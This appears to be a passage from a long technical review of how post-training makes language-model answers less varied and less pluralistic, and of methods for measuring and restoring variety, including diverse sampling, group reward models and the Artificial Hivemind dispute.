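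If raters' scores include this bonus for predictable text, the optimal policy raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the starting model told two equally good jokes 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the trained model would tell them about 94 and 6 per cent of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because HelpSteer's ratings are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Familiarity decides between answers that are otherwise equally good, so it does the most harm where there are many such answers, as with jokes, stories and much personal advice.

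The evidence that people prefer predictable writing is good but indirect. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable. Some of the measured preference may therefore be for quality that the correctness rating didn't capture.

### Preferences that raters never get to express

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, and developers usually produce those answers by sampling from a model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every sampled reply is secular, a religious rater picks the best secular one, and the dataset records a preference for it.

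To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected some of these replies to express contrasting values. The contrasts included traditional against secular values, and "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. When a model produced four candidates, the usual maximum in preference collection, the set included a traditional reply 15 per cent of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. Raising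 the temperature did not reliably help. The exact figures depend on a GPT-4o judge that agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, but errors at that rate could not explain so lopsided a pattern.

Adding more raters, or more representative ones, cannot fix a dataset whose candidate responses are too similar. The researchers tried four standard methods of adapting a model, and none learned traditional or survival-oriented preferences well from ordinary candidate responses, even when those came from 21 different models. The methods worked much better when the responses were deliberately varied, which is a change to how the training data is designed.

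### Where in training the variety goes

These mechanisms all operate when a model learns from preferences. Before that stage, most developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the base model on example requests paired with good answers so that it learns to respond like an assistant. After preference training, they often add a round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Developers of a few open models publish a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage the answers become alike.

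Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version was trained to reason before answering, and the "Instruct" version to answer directly. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

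| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing to the data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other AI models, while Instruct's came from more varied sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the variety that model had lost. Both finished with about a third of the original variety, so the data seem to have affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained.

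Some of the variety that Think lost was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved fewer problems, getting between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems right, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

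Think's losses were among the steepest, at 78 per cent, on PRISM, a collection of conversations that touch on contested values. This figure is the most worrying for pluralism, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the measure shows that answers have become more alike but not which views have disappeared. Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another, which may mean that several positions survived or that the model was incoherent. On story prompts, its vocabulary grew more varied as its stories grew more alike, so a developer who counted distinct words would have found an increase in diversity.

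Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity between answers further back, to the base model. In the open model families Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, they found that answers to 100 open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages increased the similarity only modestly. To test whether the fine-tuning examples cause the similarity, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model still tended to repeat one image for most of them.

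Next they added one metaphor per topic to the examples. When it used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not adopt food images such as "time is a sandwich" at all. The base models could also converge without fine-tuning. After the opening words "Sure! Happy to help", Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors.

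Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results support only a weaker claim, because fine-tuning did establish an implausible time metaphor once they had repeated it five to seven times. They tested fine-tuning on only one small model and five topics, and did not examine the text from which the base model learned its favourites.

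In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models to make random choices, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9, in 100 different phrasings. The base models' answers varied with the phrasing, so that one wording produced mostly 7s while another favoured 1s. After supervised fine-tuning, every phrasing gave nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched one the base model had already shown. Preference training then concentrated the answers further on the most common choices in that distribution.

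Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one tree, one tool and so on, and checked how often open models gave the answer most common across all of them. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share was 23 per cent in the base model, 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 57 per cent at the end of training. Part of that rise reflects the base model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities directly. The base models already ranked the common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. The word "serendipity" fits this pattern less well. Asked to pick any word, the base Olmo model never chose it in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning it was the top choice, at 14 per cent, and later stages cut it to 2 per cent.

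Other researchers blame preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, reduced it. Afterwards, for 40 to 79 per cent of questions on a truthfulness test, all the answers had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data, and that some models start out more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

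These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different tasks and measures. The Olmo 3 results also suggest why models lose variety at different stages. A model that loses most of its variety in fine-tuning has little left to lose in preference training, while one fine-tuned on broader examples has more. Training after the base model can also reverse the trend towards one answer. In Parikh's census, DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories. Its successor v3.2, built from the same base, did so in only seven.

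None of these stage-by-stage studies tests what happens when people with different values rank the answers. Olmo 3's preference data include pairs judged by a GPT model, so its narrowing at that stage may not reflect human disagreement. The Borda and sharpening results are mathematically sound, but it is unknown how much of the narrowing in deployed products they explain, and the companies behind the most widely used models do not publish copies of them from each training stage.

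The remaining dispute is over what a developer should change. Karouzos and colleagues advise drawing fine-tuning examples from many different models, though they expect this to slow the loss more than prevent it. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse examples will solve a problem that begins in pre-training. Neither team has tested this by training a model on a full-sized, deliberately varied set of examples.

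## Training models on disagreement

A developer who wants a model to learn from disagreement has to decide which raters to ask, which answers to show them, how to record their judgements, and what to train the model to maximise. Early mistakes limit later choices, because no training method can recover a view that no rater held or had the chance to choose.

### Whom to ask

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the choice of raters changes the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge replies to prompts about gender, drawn from a pool of 1,761. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so some were offensive. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Men rated the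 replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models on one group's ratings at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings by a similar margin. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. These effects are modest, and they do not show that liberal or White raters produce better models, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model even though the raters disagreed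 about what that standard should be.

Recruiting a representative group is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of 15,000 people found that current models lean secular, recruited another 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences. They wanted raters to match each country's AI users by age, gender, ethnicity and education. But in India, 69 per cent of the raters were men and 74 per cent were under 35. In the United States, 77 per cent were graduates, and twice as many leaned left as right. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select 2,215 people who were roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics.

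### Which answers to show

Raters cannot show that they disagree when the answers are all alike, so Zhang and colleagues hand-picked the contrasting replies for their survey of 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four replies to each. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. A choice scored 0 for traditional or survival values, 0.5 for balance, and 1 for secular or self-expression values.

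People's average scores varied mostly within countries, which looked much alike. The 41 per cent overlap between people and the 21 models is the share of people whose scores on both dimensions were at least as high as those of the lowest-scoring models in English.

The 41 per cent figure is rough because it excludes every time someone chose the default Llama reply, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. The default usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so including it moves people's scores towards the models', although many people in each country still fall on the survival side. Without it, a typical American's score rests on perhaps three choices per dimension, so some of the spread between people is probably chance.

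In ordinary preference collection, developers sample each candidate reply independently. If each reply has a 4 per cent chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four will include at least one traditional reply about 15 per cent of the time, the average Zhang and colleagues measured. Raising that chance to 60 per cent would take 23 replies.

Their alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes a reply less likely if the set already contains a similar one. The simplest version prompts a single model to generate four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets that included a traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share that included a survival-oriented one from 30 to 53 per cent.

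Replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. Four independent replies from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for diverse values, one reply suggested talking through the task, another proposed working on it for five minutes, and a third defended slowing down.

To test whether varied candidates help a model learn, the researchers took 5,463 prompts from PRISM, the collection of conversations about contested values. GPT-4o chose the candidate that best expressed one particular value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 608 new prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the smaller Llama expressed the target value better after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation than before.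 A result of 50 per cent means training had no effect.

| Target value | Independent replies, one model | Independent replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Asking one model for varied replies helped much more than using replies from 21 models, but not in every case. When the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the model, the smaller Llama scored 43 per cent on survival values with the varied replies and 49 per cent with the replies from 21 models.

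GPT-4o always favoured the same value within each test, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a value from varied candidates, but not what happens when real people disagree. The method also depends on the model's representation of diverse values, so it may miss the outlook of a community that the model has learned little about.

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment. Raters began each conversation by choosing among three deliberately varied replies and a default one, then chose among four varied replies to each later message. The published dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset of values from several countries, uses Community Alignment for comparison.

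### How to record disagreement

A dataset can show that people disagree about a reply only if several people have judged it. PRISM has one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. But Zhang and colleagues excluded politics, health and human rights when they generated its shared prompts. Raters could raise these subjects themselves, but then nobody else judged replies to the same message.

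The format of a judgement also affects how much it records about a rater's preferences. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's raters scored replies from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's raters only picked their favourite of four, which leaves the order of the other three unknown. With only a favourite recorded, a rater who loved two of the replies and a rater who could barely tolerate the best one may leave identical records. Community Alignment's raters gave written reasons for 44 per cent of their choices, and these can recover some of the missing information.

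To measure how much the rating scale matters, Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic using the original five-point ratings, then repeated the training with the ratings reduced to three or two points. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings, so having less data may explain part of its disadvantage.

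They also compared five ways of treating disagreement between raters, who numbered about three per reply.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. However, averaging the ratings, which discards the disagreement, worked almost as well as keeping it. A simpler explanation for the results is that the two best methods use every rating. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the 1,761 replies, so training only on unanimous ratings leaves about 260 replies. The experiment also measured only how toxic the models were, so it cannot show whether keeping all the ratings made them better at representing a minority's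 views.

### What to optimise

If a developer fits a single score to detailed records of disagreement, the detail is lost. A pooled score can favour everyone's second choice, and a model tuned to it may give a narrowly preferred answer almost every time. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which can produce different answers from the same ratings.

Suppose ten people rate three replies to a grieving user. Seven prefer the reply that offers secular comfort, and three prefer the one that offers religious comfort. The third reply offers sympathy and asks whether the user would like to talk about faith.

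| Reply | Rating from each of the 7 | Rating from each of the 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Lower group rating | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2 | 70% |
| Religious | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2 | 30% |
| Asks first | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The plain average selects the secular reply, which three people dislike.

#### Predicting a distribution of scores

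In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts how much opinions of an answer vary, as well as how good it is on average. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A cautious developer can use the extra information to penalise disputed answers, for instance by scoring each one μ − σ. In the example, this cuts the secular reply's score from 6.9 to 3.7, so the reply that asks first wins with 6.0. But the standard deviation does not reveal whether the people who dislike one answer are the same people who dislike another.

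Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replaced the single reward model with a small set of them. Each reward model r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to one. For every pair of answers, the reward models that prefer a should have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer a:

Σ α_j · 1[r_j(a) > r_j(b)] ≈ share of people who prefer a to b

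The term 1[…] is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. In the example, two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match every comparison. A product could then show the user the reply each model scores highest, let the user choose between the two outlooks, or draw one at random according to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed depends on how much error the developer accepts, not on the number of raters. In their experiments, sets of reward models matched people's choices more closely than the best possible single model. Their method does not require raters' identities, but without them it cannot identify real groups. For example, if people split evenly on every pair of three answers, the comparisons cannot show whether they form two camps with opposite rankings or six equal groups, one for each possible ranking.

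#### Giving each group its own scores

A developer who knows which choices came from the same person can look for groups directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave each group u its own reward model, r_u. If w_u is the group's share of the raters, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a is a mixture of the groups' Bradley-Terry predictions:

P(a beats b) = Σ w_u · e^(r_u(a)) / (e^(r_u(a)) + e^(r_u(b)))

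One algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. When GPT-4 simulated the raters, the algorithm put every rater in the correct group by the fourth round.

They also showed why a minority might need its own reward model. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the figure fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

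Real groups are harder to define than simulated ones. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On toxicity, conservatives scored 0.33 and Black raters 0.44, with the other groups in between. A reward model for conservatives would therefore still average away disagreement, only within a smaller population. Halpern and colleagues add that preferences change with context, so a group that agrees about one topic may split over another.

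Small groups also provide little data, as in any finely divided survey. Community Alignment's balanced US sample has 350 people, of whom about 34 are Black, or roughly 17 of each gender. Developers can't simply add more groups to the mixture either. Wu and Bodhwani explain that group results add up to the population's only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, and a person can be both Black and religious.

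#### Protecting the worst-off group

Separate reward models do not settle what to do when a product must give everyone the same answer. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy π that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise min_u [average r_u(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Without the usual penalty in the last term, this rule selects the reply that asks first. Both groups rate that reply 6, while each of the other replies gets a 2 from one group.

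Chakraborty and colleagues tested this rule on three pairs of simulated groups, comparing it with a single reward model trained on ratings in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The rule raised the smaller group's win rate against the untuned model by 10 to 15 percentage points without lowering the larger group's. The tests used only 50 prompts, so any single result could be due to chance, but the smaller group's win rate rose in all three pairs.

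Protecting a minority can leave others worse off. In the example, seven people receive a reply they rate 6 instead of one they rate 9. The rule would make the same choice if the minority were one person in a thousand. It can also give raters a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction, because the least satisfied group determines the result.

*APPA* (2026) applies group-fair training to real opinion surveys, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses rules under which raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and follows that person's preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some connections between preference training and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

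#### Matching a spread of valid answers

Random dictatorship would give the secular reply 70 per cent of the time and the religious one 30 per cent of the time. A developer can also train a model to produce this split, by minimising

−Σ P_H(y) · log π(y)

where P_H(y) is the share of people who favour answer y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal for every answer.

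The trained model would never give the reply that asks first, because it is nobody's favourite, whereas the worst-group rule would always give it. Like other distributional targets, the split suits a simulated poll better than personal advice, because a grieving user who wanted religious comfort would receive the secular reply seven times out of ten.

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed changing the penalty in preference training so that the tuned model favors each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues instead trained base models directly on varied answers. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chat preferences and random numbers. A training example usually starts with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. To predict the first output,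 the model has to spread its probability over all the outputs the description allows. It can then use each output to improve its next prediction, much as someone might guess a person's views on taxes after hearing their views on welfare.

The researchers first showed that ordinary post-training can damage this ability. Post-trained models were less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons using data from new sources, spectrum-tuned models were more accurate than the base models in 3 and less accurate in 2. But in 14 of the 15, they had lower loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives the true answer a lower probability.

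When Google's Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, it was right 42.6 per cent of the time after spectrum tuning (with a loss of 1.36), 42.1 per cent as a base model (1.50) and 40.4 per cent after ordinary post-training (4.10). On this task, spectrum tuning barely improved the model's best guesses but made its estimates of their uncertainty much more accurate.

### Training methods and competing goals

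Training a model to do better on one goal can make it worse at another. The spectrum-tuned version of Gemma was right 38.6 per cent of the time when predicting which chatbot replies individual users would prefer, compared with 44.6 per cent for the ordinary post-trained version. Sorensen and colleagues trained the spectrum-tuned version only to match distributions, not to hold conversations, so a developer could not simply use it in place of an assistant.

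Ali and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two kinds of feedback. Direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.243 when they trained only on toxicity ratings, but by 0.159 when they added ratings of emotional awareness. The combined training improved emotional awareness no more than training on either kind of rating alone.

They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by comparison with the others. With both kinds of rating, it lowered toxicity by only 0.020. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with varied candidates, the smaller Llama expressed traditional values better than the original model 83 per cent of the time after GRPO and 81 per cent after direct preference optimisation, so GRPO is not necessarily a poor method for learning values in general. Changing the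 candidate answers made far more difference in those experiments than changing the algorithm.

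## Testing whether answers are too alike, and varying them

Most companies that build products on a language model cannot retrain it, but they can test whether its answers are too alike and change how they prompt it and sample from it to vary them. The test is simple to run, but its results are easy to misinterpret, and researchers still disagree about the best-known ones.

### How to run the test

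The test needs prompts that have several good answers, preferably real prompts from users. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short messages that people had sent to GPT-4, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended. Asking each question in several wordings keeps the result from depending on one phrasing.

The developer then asks each question many times, each time in a new conversation with the product's usual settings. Ten attempts are too few to find rare answers. If a model gives an answer 5 per cent of the time, ten attempts have a 60 per cent chance of missing it, and fifty have an 8 per cent chance. Changing the temperature setting may have no effect, because some services ignore it. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero from 105 models, 47 varied their answers as much as before.

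Next, the developer groups answers that do the same job for the user. "Time is a river" and "time flows like a stream" use the same metaphor, so they go together. Advice is harder to group. Two answers may both recommend a care home, one for the mother's safety and the other to spare her daughter. They belong together only if the developer is studying recommendations rather than reasons. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) based their grouping on human judgement. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, sorted each model's answers into groups and counted the groups.

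A plain count ignores how lopsided the groups are. Entropy takes this into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose ten answers about where an ageing parent should live split 5, 3 and 2 between a care home, her own home and her child's home. The three terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, so the entropy is about 1.49 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of answers, about 2.8. The answers are as varied as if the model chose equally among 2.8 options. If the split were 8, 1 and 1, there would still be three distinct answers, but the effective number would be only 1.9.

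Grouping thousands of long answers takes time, so many researchers measure embedding similarity instead. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Researchers average it over every pair of answers, or 1,225 pairs for 50 answers. Very different sets of answers can have the same average. Suppose two metaphors with the same image score 0.85 and two with different images score 0.70. Eight river metaphors and two thief metaphors would then average about 0.80, but so could ten river metaphors with more varied wording.

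Nonsensical answers lower the average similarity among a model's answers, which makes the model look more varied than it is. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures validity as well as diversity. Validity is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers it gives divided by the number that exist.

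### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They set the temperature to 1 and used top-p sampling, which here drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. They give detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8.

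Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases.

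In the paper's most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that repeated exposure to such similar answers could make human thought more uniform.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged this reading, finding that the models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. The researchers collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. (The shares add up to more than 100 because some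 answers offered several metaphors.) Another 23 images appeared in fewer than seven answers each. The researchers also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of those and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

This affects which remedies could work. If the models could produce only two metaphors, adding a third would require changing the models, but if rarer ones already turn up, a better prompt might bring them out more often. Many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several, mostly from five of the 15 models, which weakens the argument. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the famous example overstates the usual problem.

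Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a high score does not prove that two answers share an idea. However, the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence.

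Neither team had a matched set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that constantly makes this comparison may be imitating them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) partly filled this gap by comparing answers that volunteers had written for an open dataset with answers from 23 open models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did in every language except Basque. The table combines the paper's averages with Schaeffer and colleagues' medians. Both studies used the same embedding model but different prompts, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

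| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same prompt but different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model asked repeatedly | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Even when models express different ideas, their answers look more alike than two people's answers do. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a shared style. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result for one model asked repeatedly, but Davey and colleagues did not run this check when comparing different models. They also had only about three human answers per prompt.

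Jiang and colleagues have established that models, including those from different companies, write very similar texts in reply to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues have established that these similarity scores cannot measure how many ideas the texts contain, and that the two-cluster description was wrong, but they do not claim that the models' answers are varied. *NoveltyBench* offers more direct evidence on ideas because it counts distinct answers, and it found significantly less variety in 20 leading models than among human writers. But the program it uses to group answers makes errors. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the program scores 0.81 at telling equivalent pairs from distinct ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of these experiments tested whether reading the answers makes people think more alike.

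### The One-Word Census

A researcher can avoid embeddings by asking for answers short enough for a computer to match exactly. Parikh, whose results on training stages appeared earlier, put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common one, "honesty", made up 23 per cent.

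When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. When asked to name a condiment, models that didn't answer "ketchup" answered "mustard" 91 per cent of the time.

Parikh could compare the models with people for 20 categories, using an older study in which US undergraduates listed members of each. On average, the most common first answer accounted for 36 per cent of people's first answers and 69 per cent of the models'. Only 31 per cent of people named "oak" as their first tree. The models also rarely gave some answers that were popular with people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14 per cent of people, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

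The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave one. But asking for a single word did not create the pattern. When Parikh dropped that requirement, "oak" still came first 95 per cent of the time. The census is strong evidence that models share default choices, but a preference for oaks is little evidence of how they treat contested values.

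### Which ideas disappear

Pluralism depends on which answers a model drops, as well as how many. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best or most promising way to tackle climate change, wording the question 64 ways and sampling 50 answers to each wording. They extracted the solutions from each answer, sorted them into 48 topics, and compared base models with post-trained versions from the same eight families.

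Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in the smaller base models. If a base model mentioned it in 20 per cent of answers, a post-trained model with those higher odds would mention it in 92 per cent. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became rarer. Four commercial models mentioned nuclear energy more often, but rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. There were similar shifts on poverty and homelessness, where models came to favour universal basic income and retraining over reform of landlords or pensions.

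These results show a change in emphasis that an overall diversity score would miss, but not that the models are wrong to favour renewable energy. Many of the prompts asked for the "best" solution in one sentence, so a model that follows instructions well should name fewer solutions. A developer could check this by asking for "the main approaches" instead and seeing whether political ones reappear.

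### Changing how the model samples

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to vary a model's answers, but it works poorly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models to find out why, partly on tasks where every valid answer is known, such as naming a random US state. They found that models put most of the probability on very few valid tokens and rank many other valid tokens below invalid ones. A higher temperature therefore shifts much of the probability to invalid tokens before it reaches the rarer valid ones.

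The loss of diversity grows with the length of the answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a limit for an idealised case in which all valid tokens rank above all invalid ones and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly every answer must be valid, each point with a real choice of tokens at least halves the diversity that temperature can achieve. After ten such points, the model's effective number of answers is at most about a thousandth of the number of valid answers.

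Other samplers cut off unlikely tokens. Min-p sampling keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 6 per cent when the top token's probability is 60 per cent, and 0.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. The sampler therefore allows less likely tokens when the model is less confident. But no cutoff can separate good tokens from bad ones if the model ranks some bad ones above good ones.

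Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at a temperature of 2. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes from this that the solution has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampler's failure is no evidence about other remedies, and that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity. They are right that the conclusion does not follow. Another version of the paper is more cautious, calling sampling methods "an important part of the solution" and training another.

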